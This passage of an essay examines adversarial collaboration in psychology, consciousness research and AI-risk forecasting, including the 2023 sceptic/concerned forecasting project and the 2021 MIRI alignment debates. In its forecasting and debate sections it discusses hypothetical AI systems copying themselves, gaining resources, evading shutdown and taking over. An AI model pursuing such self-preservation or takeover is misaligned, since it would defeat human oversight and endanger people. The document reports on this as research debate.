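Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants in adversarial collaborations whether the projects had been worth it, and reported the answers in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects, including those just described. Replies came from 29 people on 13 projects, three of whom had been arbiters.

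| Question | Answers from 29 participants |
|---|---|
| Did you or your opponent change beliefs? | About 34% yes, 24% no, 41% "it's complicated" |
| Was it harder than a similar project? | Most said yes |
| How good was the result, compared with your other work? | Most said better; nobody said worse |
| Was there personal conflict? | The most common answer was none |
| Would you do it again? | 27 yes, of whom 9 had reservations |

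The 34% is about ten people, and it is less encouraging than it looks. Participants who reported a change usually said that both sides had moved equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side. All 29 may have been right, since in many of the projects, each theory turned out to hold under different conditions. Isch and colleagues also suggest that motivated reasoning persists even in a study that both sides designed.

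Most of the extra work came at the start, when the opponents had to agree on definitions and methods. Several participants thought this saved trouble later, and one found the usual sequence of article, comment and reply "much more confrontational". The arbiters paused heated meetings, moved the two sides into separate email threads and chased people who missed deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Participants advised others to pick open-minded opponents, to write everything down beforehand, and to include junior researchers, who have less invested in the theories.

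These answers come almost entirely from people whose projects succeeded. The search for published work could not find collaborations that collapsed early. It did find one whose members gave up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody who had started a project and abandoned it replied. Of the 29 people who replied, 27 (93%) would do it again. Nobody knows how many people dropped out of such projects, but if another 29 had and none of them would try again, the rate among everyone who started would be 47%.

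The sample also leaves out people who declined to begin a collaboration. Isch and colleagues think that researchers who suspect their theory is weak may be especially reluctant, which would help explain why no participant reported defeat. They suggest recruiting a theory's more distant supporters when its leaders refuse. That might work for an alignment agenda with dozens of researchers, but a small team could disown whatever its distant supporters had agreed to. The collaborators also rated the quality of their own work, just after putting more effort than usual into it.

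### Two theories of consciousness

Most of those projects tested a single effect. The Cogitate consortium ran a joint test of two research programmes, which is closer to what a critic of an alignment agenda would want. Researchers in each programme had collected favourable evidence for years without testing their programme against the other.

Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), led by Stanislas Dehaene, hold that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), led by Giulio Tononi, start from the features of experience and ask what kind of physical network could have them. They identify consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and think this network is probably towards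 the back of the cortex.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues explain in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test. The consortium therefore tested each camp's predictions about where and when conscious activity occurs in the brain. The theories' leaders helped to choose the predictions and agreed to criteria for passing or failing, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues set out in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

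They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, from different angles, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for particular targets, so only some pictures mattered to the task. Of the participants, 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow, and 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The researchers tuned their methods on a third of the fMRI and magnetic data and ran the test on the rest.

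| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from GNWT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person is seeing? | Best at the back; adding the front will not help | At the front as well | Faces or objects: both places. Viewing angle: clearly at the back, barely or not at all at the front |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it goes | Some lasting activity at the back; a response at the front at the start but not at the end |
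| Which areas fall into step with each other? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Areas at the back with the front, briefly | Neither, on the measure chosen in advance |

The result in the second row was the worst for GNWT. Of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The method found that pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere, so it was able to detect it. IIT's prediction on the same question passed, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the picture lasted, and information about a face's angle faded after half a second. The result in the third row challenged IIT most directly. A different measure, which the researchers had not planned to rely on, did show the brief link to the front that GNWT's supporters expected.

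The consortium declined to name a winner. It had weighted the predictions by importance beforehand but had no formal rule for combining results from different measurements. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs one. They asked readers to judge the evidence themselves, and each camp added its own interpretation.

IIT's supporters said the results confirmed that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony partly to poor electrode coverage, since only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. They also suggested that it might occur at a lower frequency than they had predicted. A defence of the other theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, counted the frontal response to a picture's appearance as a success. It objected that the experiment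 could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because participants could clearly see every picture.

The objection has some merit, but Dehaene had approved the design years before. The consortium also used clear pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal. The coverage problem is harder to dismiss, because surgeons place electrodes according to patients' medical needs. In both cases the supporters gave up a detail about the brain and kept the core of the theory, as Ferrante and colleagues had warned they could.

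Alignment researchers could discount an unwelcome result in the same way. If a joint test showed that debates between today's models do not help judges, proponents of debate could answer, perhaps correctly, that nobody had trained those models close to an equilibrium. A critic who wants the result to count should ask them to state this objection before the test, along with what result would count against the equilibrium argument itself.

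The project also failed to prevent disputes outside the consortium. Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper and has a theory of his own, judged that it did not test the theories meaningfully. In September 2023 he and other critics published an open letter with 124 signatories that called IIT pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues later replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Another critic, Joel Snyder, complained that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) develop this point in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, arguing that where several theories predict the same measurement, an experiment can count against one of them without showing which of the others is better.

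Lau told Zimmer that he didn't get the impression that the results had "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, hoped at best that "other people may change their minds". By that standard, a collaboration that moves neither camp can still be useful if students and funders who have not yet chosen a theory read it. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

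The work took seven years. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's own history, dates the first planning meeting to March 2018. The pandemic interrupted data collection, the team presented its results in June 2023, and *Nature* published them on 30 April 2025 after several rounds of review. Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proposed debate in 2018. A joint test of debate that began then and took seven years would have reported its results just as debate's proponents were introducing a new protocol.

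Supporters of the two theories are still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice, animals in which researchers can place electrodes where they need them to test the theories.

### When the theories are about different things

GNWT and IIT at least make conflicting predictions about the same pictures and brain areas. INTREPID, another collaboration on consciousness, compares three theories that have less in common, and its members have openly discussed the problems this causes.

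One of the three theories holds that what a person sees can change only if they actively look or attend. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) test this in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* with an illusion in which a still spot vanishes from awareness while a pattern moves around it. In one condition, participants move their eyes to where the spot was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves, so that the eye receives the same image. If actively looking matters, the spot should reappear sooner when participants move their eyes.

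The other two theories, one of which is again IIT, do not require looking. Their supporters have to add assumptions to predict anything about this experiment, so they are less confident in their predictions, some of which agree. Robinson and colleagues add that searching for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral matters.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose supporters of the looking theory are 90% confident that the spot will come back sooner, and supporters of IIT are 60% confident that it will. If it does, the odds shift towards the looking theory by a factor of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If it doesn't, they shift towards IIT by a factor of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The experiment could therefore weaken the case for the looking theory much more than it could strengthen it.

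The remedy is to run several experiments, each testing the central claims of one theory. Every camp predicts every result and states its confidence, and nobody announces an outcome until all the results are in. This seems sound, but it is slow. The group formed at workshops in late 2020 and was still collecting data for this experiment five years later.

Alignment agendas differ from one another at least as much. Debate researchers make claims about whether judges will reach the right answers, while interpretability researchers make claims about what they can find inside models. In an experiment with judges, the interpretability researchers would have to improvise a prediction. A fair comparison would need at least one experiment for each agenda. The two groups would first have to agree that they were competing, since a developer could use both methods.

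### Can AI systems make it cheaper?

Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration comes early, when opponents sort out their claims and argue over designs. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* that they had given part of this work to large language models. The dispute was about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. One question was whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewers' own community.

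The models extracted each camp's claims from its writings, organised them to show where the camps disagreed, and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered studies, which found that people did overestimate more in that case. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

That is a better outcome than most of the others. The team also recorded participants' confidence instead of relying on their memories, as a project on AI risk had done with its forecasters. But the question was narrow, and a pair of experiments could answer it. The team did not compare its approach with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the question or the people, rather than the models, may explain the outcome.

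The researchers also hoped that both sides would see a language model as an impartial observer. Psychologists who disagree about faces have little reason to object, but alignment researchers might if the collaboration was testing the agenda of the company that made the model, or if the dispute was about whether such models can be trusted to report honestly. They could still let a model draft the list of claims, as long as each side checked its own claims.

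## What happened when forecasters who disagreed about AI risk worked together?

Psychologists and neuroscientists can usually end an adversarial collaboration with an experiment. People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century can't run one, and they may learn who was right too late for it to matter. They can still estimate the probability of a catastrophe, explain their estimates to each other, and say which earlier events would change those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has organised this twice, first as a large tournament and then as a small adversarial collaboration.

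### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

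The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for four months, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Some readers suspected that the two sides had never understood each other. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped". Another participant saw the discussion decline as the tournament went on. If these complaints were right, more time with better-informed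 opponents should have brought the two sides closer together.

### Eight weeks in 2023

The institute tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. The organisers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The other 11, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

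The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Participants argued on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each sceptic also had a video call with a concerned participant. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, so the calls combined something like Rapoport's procedure with a double crux session. The moderators sat in on about 35 of these hour-long calls.

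The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned participants. The sceptics also had more to read, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The project was therefore a more thorough test of Alexander's complaint, that sceptics had not absorbed the case for concern, than of the same complaint about the concerned participants.

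| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the concerned group's median forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics' median. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them, but the sceptics' mean fell, further from the concerned group, because some of the highest forecasts came down. One more sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.

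Little of that movement came from the discussion. GPT-4 had appeared in March 2023, and politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited policy responses, and one of them had dropped from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, a fifth had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. The project had no comparison group forecasting over the same two months without talking to the other side, so it couldn't measure how much the news alone changed people's forecasts.

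In the survey by Isch and colleagues, about a third of adversarial collaborators said that somebody's beliefs had changed. In this collaboration, 11 of the 22 participants moved towards the other side, but the size of their shifts and the reasons for them make this result less encouraging than the comparison suggests.

The sceptics cared about the risk, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The disagreement did not come from the demanding definition of catastrophe, which excluded events that left a few thousand survivors who later rebuilt. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the concerned forecasters and 1% among the sceptics.

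### Did the two sides understand each other?

After the project, the organisers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for it.

| Sceptics' reasons for lower risk | Did the concerned group's list include it? |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
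| It is hard to kill everyone | Yes |
| The arguments are theoretical and lack real examples | Yes |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | Roughly: people have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There is little evidence that AI systems will want to harm people | No |
| 2100 is too soon | No |

The sceptics did about as well at stating the other side's case. They listed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, the weakness of historical comparisons, and commercial pressure to be careless. They also knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, wrote in the other side's voice, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

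Rosenberg and colleagues infer that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They call the evidence for this moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, partly because each group's list of the other's arguments has gaps. The concerned group's list omits timing and the goals of AI systems, which turned out to be two of the main points of disagreement, although a few individuals touched on them. The sceptics' list omits the concerned group's claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Several concerned participants started from that claim, so a sceptic who missed it could know all their other arguments and still not see why they estimated the risk at 25%.

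The survey question was also a poor test of understanding because it asked for the *best* arguments, which invites a steelman. Sceptics cited simple caution about anything that might be extremely dangerous as one of the best reasons for concern far more often than the concerned participants did. That may be the argument sceptics found easiest to accept, rather than one the other side relied on.

Raters judged the reasons blind in the British study by Brand and colleagues, but nobody rated these summaries that way. The researchers compared the lists themselves, and broad headings such as "killing everyone is hard" make two lists look more alike than the reasoning behind them. The organisers asked participants for their general opinion of the other group, but not whether it had understood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group,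 while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some added that the other group was still misunderstanding their arguments.

Participants also forecast how their views would change if particular events happened, so the organisers could have set a harder test by asking Blake to predict a concerned participant's answers to those questions. Someone who can do that knows how the other person's argument works, and the score would not depend on anyone's opinion of the summary.

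Even so, the project makes Alexander's explanation much less likely. The sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it, could name most of the opposing arguments, and still gave a median of 0.12%.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour. For each event, participants estimated its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it didn't happen, using the total-probability formula from the discussion of double crux.

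They scored each event by how much a person could expect to learn from it. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and picks an event with a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The participant can expect to be less uncertain afterward, but the average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, because anyone who expected their estimate to fall should already have lowered it.

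The published scores fit a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a probability *p* it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is one bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The participant's uncertainty is 0.811 bits at the start. It falls to 0.335 if the event happens and rises to 0.878 if it doesn't, because 29.7% is closer to an even chance than 25%. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits. The event is therefore worth 0.042 bits, or about 5% of what the participant would learn from an oracle that knew whether the catastrophe would happen.

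The best question was roughly that good for the median concerned participant. For the median sceptic, it was worth about 10% of the oracle's answer. Sceptics started with less uncertainty, so they expected to learn much less in absolute terms. The logarithm gives weight to small probabilities, so a sceptic's move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%.

Scoring events by expected change makes some famous disputes look unimportant. An event gets a low score if a forecaster is nearly sure it won't happen, even if it would terrify them, or if it is likely but wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. The table gives each group's median chance that an event will happen by 2030, then its median estimate of the risk of catastrophe with and without the event. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not fit the formula.

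| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
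| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Learning how AI affects economic growth would not have changed the median forecaster's view of AI risk on either side, although people often argue about growth as if it would settle how dangerous AI is. Learning whether a law required companies to test AI models before releasing them would not have changed it either.

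Of the events due by 2030, each group expected to learn most from people on its own side changing their minds. If Paul Christiano and two of the other named researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants are simply deferring to their own side. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too, whereas opponents who do so may only have been persuaded by another bad argument.

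### The best shared crux and its 5%

The first question in the table was the most likely to bring the two sides closer to agreement. It was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the outside world. Such a finding would give sceptics the kind of demonstration they wanted instead of theory.

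For each event, the researchers calculated how much it would narrow the gap within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair for this event was Blake, at 0.20%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
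| Gap between them | | about 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

If METR reports these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will move closer only if METR finds nothing. To combine the two outcomes, the researchers used a probability of 22.17%, derived from the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. Simple weighting gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, down from 22.7. The researchers' logarithmic score gives 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%.

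Even this small figure depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, a reduction of about 8%. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a reassuring result is more likely than Yael does. So a good shared crux has to be relevant to both sides, and they have to disagree about whether it will happen and roughly agree about what would follow if it did.

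The pairs also varied a lot around the middle one. The METR question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both versions. Answering it would remove 23% of the disagreement between the sceptic "Flint" and the concerned "Riley", but a few other pairs would move further apart. Some concerned participants would even be reassured if METR found the abilities, because it would show that the tests worked and might lead governments to act. A critic who quotes "the concerned view" of such a finding is therefore describing a group that disagrees about whether it is good news.

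The researchers had hoped for better cruxes and invited readers to send some in. They suggest that better ones may be scarce because, if a single question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. They also have no figure for the combined effect of several events. For example, participants didn't say how they would react if METR found the abilities and an AI system also began to write and release its own successors.

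Some of the conditional forecasts may be unreliable. One question was about two incidents in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they had ten minutes to forecast. It fell to 17% when they had about an hour, which was lower than their estimate if the incidents didn't happen. The group had also expected new policies to have little effect on its views, but within weeks several members had become less worried because of policy.

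*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* credits the project with doing more than other forecasting work to explain its participants' disagreement, but says the cruxes still don't help readers update their model of the world. I think this is a fair criticism of the scores. A reader who learns that METR's finding is worth 5% still doesn't know why Blake would dismiss it. The participants' written reasons are more useful for understanding that.

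### What they were disagreeing about

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But when asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics gave a median answer of 2450 and the concerned gave 2045. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption even of technology that worked.

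A large part of what looked like a dispute over whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. For that period, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The concerned group's median probability that at least one would happen was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 (35%, against 7.6% for the sceptics). The sceptics put 12% between 2100 and 2200 and 20% over the eight centuries after that.

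A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found some of these questions hard to interpret. This reader broadly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes, and so found the focus on extinction misleading. The reader was also unsure whether the question about AI replacing humans covered people choosing to follow AI advisers who really served their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into AI systems. Some of the 405-year gap between the medians may exist because forecasters interpreted that question differently.

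The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics assume things will go well by default, list the steps that would all have to go wrong, and multiply their probabilities to get a small chance of disaster. Concerned participants assume things will go badly, list the steps that would all have to go right, and get a small chance of survival. With four steps at 50% each, the sceptic's chance of disaster is about 6%, while the concerned participant's is about 94%. Neither calculation contains a mistake that the other person could point out. The results differ mainly because of the choice of default, which no event due by 2030 would settle directly.

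### What later results say

The tournament's early questions give some evidence of who forecasts AI well. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review by the Forecasting Research Institute, checked 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four tests, and the experts had given it 24.6%. One of the tests was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

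Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Participants' accuracy also didn't correlate with their view of the long-term risk, though the groups' scores were so close together that a weak link would have been hard to find. For now, a good record on short-term questions is little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

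Most of the cruxes from 2023 have a 2030 deadline, about four years away as of late 2026. This matters most for the METR question, because a "no" would bring Blake and Yael closer to agreement but can't be recorded before the deadline, while a "yes" could come sooner and would push them apart.

The question about novel mathematics is closer to being resolved. AI systems have now proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so it will resolve as a "yes" unless its terms are unusually strict. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. By their own forecasts, it should hardly change either group's view of the risk. It would be worth asking them whether their views have changed, since the same people were wrong about how they would react to policy.

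### From a level of risk to a research agenda

Nobody in the project was defending an alignment agenda. The participants disagreed about how likely a disaster was, and they could have still disagreed even if they had agreed completely about whether debate or any other alignment method works. The row about a theoretical solution to alignment illustrates this. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate of the likelihood of disaster to 2% and left the median sceptic's unchanged.

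Disputes about an agenda should have better cruxes, because an agenda depends on claims that researchers can test within months. In the earlier example of debate, a researcher was 90% sure that training could bring the debaters close to equilibrium, and two critics were only 10% sure. The method used for Blake and Yael gives a middle probability of 50%. The first critic agreed with the researcher about what would follow in either case, so the expected gap between them after an experiment would be zero. The second critic had a further reason for doubt, so the expected gap would shrink from 61 points to 25, or by about 59%. These numbers are invented, but they show how weak a 5% crux is, and how two people could work out in advance whether an experiment would narrow their disagreement enough to be worth running.

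The scoring takes little time once both people have written down three numbers each, but the rest of the project took much longer. If the median hours are typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on it, not counting the moderators' time. Six researchers working on an agenda could not spend that long on each of its critics, but a critic and a proponent could exchange their numbers by email before either wrote any arguments.

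## What did the long debates between alignment researchers in 2021 and 2022 settle?

In late 2021 several well-known alignment researchers argued for hours about how hard alignment is before any of them compared forecasts, and the comparison eventually produced one small bet. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, hosted the discussions on the chat service Discord and published the transcripts. Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely difficult, debated more hopeful researchers, starting with Richard Ngo, followed by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, moderated. Others joined in, including Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky, and Soares later had a separate exchange with Karnofsky.

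Before the debates, Bergal found in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that many optimistic researchers felt they did not understand MIRI's views well. Shah was one of two who said they understood other people's viewpoints much less than they would like.

Because the participants typed everything, each could object to the other's exact words. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries in shared documents, and the others commented line by line. MIRI only removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, corrected typos and moved some messages for clarity. The plan to publish affected what people discussed. Ngo avoided geopolitics, partly because it felt sensitive to discuss in public. Soares offered to cut such passages, but Yudkowsky preferred to avoid them because the rest would make less sense without them.

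### Red cars and blue cars

The first transcript, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, covers two sessions, on 5 and 8 September 2021, which lasted about seven hours without the breaks.

Yudkowsky expected that once somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), others would have it within three months to two years, and one of them would scale it up until it destroyed the world. The first group would therefore have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His usual example was building tiny self-replicating machines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He used it only to illustrate how powerful the act would have to be, and did not propose doing it. An AI that could plan such an act would have to be very good at searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky called this ability consequentialism (he did not mean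 the ethical theory), and thought it would also let an AI take over the world. He compared this to a system trained to drive red cars, which can drive blue cars too.

Ngo thought AI systems could become far better than people at understanding the world before they became dangerously good at seeking power. Humans seek power partly because they evolved among rivals in a harsh environment, whereas developers train neural networks on different tasks. GPT-3, a language model of the time, could reason to some extent but showed few signs of having goals and became incoherent in longer texts. Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was therefore an AI making a breakthrough in alignment research.

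Yudkowsky answered that this would need more alignment than other pivotal acts, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Sixteen minutes into the first session, Ngo said that this seemed to be a crux for him.

They soon moved on to theorem-proving, which Ngo considered a clearer case, and agreed more than either might have expected. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might become superhuman at formal proofs without pursuing goals in the world. He said that if a proof could save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once. AI's recent successes in mathematics are what Ngo expected, but they aren't evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had allowed for them. They still disagreed about whether alignment research is enough like theorem-proving that an AI could become superhuman at it without pursuing such goals.

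### What Yudkowsky accepted and rejected

Ngo restated Yudkowsky's position many times, and Yudkowsky usually corrected the restatement, sometimes over how certain it sounded. In his first written summary, Ngo had Yudkowsky predicting that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", and Yudkowsky objected to "will" again. He accepted the sentence two days after his first objection, once Ngo had added "on our current trajectory".

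That was slow, but the difference was important. A critic of the first version would try to show that alignment is possible, which Yudkowsky already believed. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a safe superintelligence by simple methods. He claimed that they would not work out those methods in time.

Other corrections were about emphasis. Ngo called consequentialism "the core concept" that people fail to grasp, and Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a". Yudkowsky was puzzled by how often Ngo treated whatever Yudkowsky had "said a sentence about" as the key to his view, and he connected this with a wider failure to pass "the MIRI ITT". He suggested, uncharitably by his own account, that people lower an opponent's status by making him look obsessed with an odd idea. Ngo's simpler explanation was that the idea had kept coming up.

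Ngo's inference and the complaint about it were both reasonable. Yudkowsky spent his time on whatever Ngo doubted, so those points take up more space in the transcript than in Yudkowsky's thinking. In November he asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", because they could see what he had replied but could only guess which reply he considered the main one. Any critic who works from a conversation could use the same rule.

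The most productive restatement, in the second session, was inaccurate. Ngo asked why an AI that makes plans could not be non-consequentialist about which plans it produces, and Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that trainers can reward only the plans they like, so the AI would learn to win approval instead of planning well. Yudkowsky replied that even if the trainers avoided this problem, a plan would still be a route to an outcome, and the danger lies in how powerful that route is, whatever produced it.

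Ngo then proposed a harder case, an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but said that giving it the real world as its hypothetical would be enough to turn it back into the dangerous machine. Ngo thought they were now "getting closer to the same page". Ngo's wrong prediction had shown both of them which argument he had not yet understood, and an approved paraphrase might not have done that.

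These sessions are good evidence of how well Ngo understood Yudkowsky, but poor evidence of how well Yudkowsky understood Ngo. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted he could do it "in a non-straw way", since he couldn't see why theorem-proving should tell anyone much about alignment research. Ngo ended up writing the summaries of both sides. He also argued that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one big abstraction, as Yudkowsky had in an earlier dispute about self-improving AI. At the end of the second session, Soares said he hoped Yudkowsky would learn to paraphrase this criticism to Ngo's satisfaction.

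Yudkowsky doubted that any summary could convey his view. He compared his opponents to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design, and thought they needed homework exercises more than arguments. The last transcript, by Shah and Yudkowsky, opens with public comments by Ngo, who could not tell whether "consequentialism" was a precise idea or only a suggestive metaphor, and wanted to know what it had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, like asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful when the useful question is how Newton knows that the planets move as his equations describe. Correcting the summaries could not settle this disagreement, because a critic can repeat a view accurately and still not know what it predicts.

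### Soares's laser

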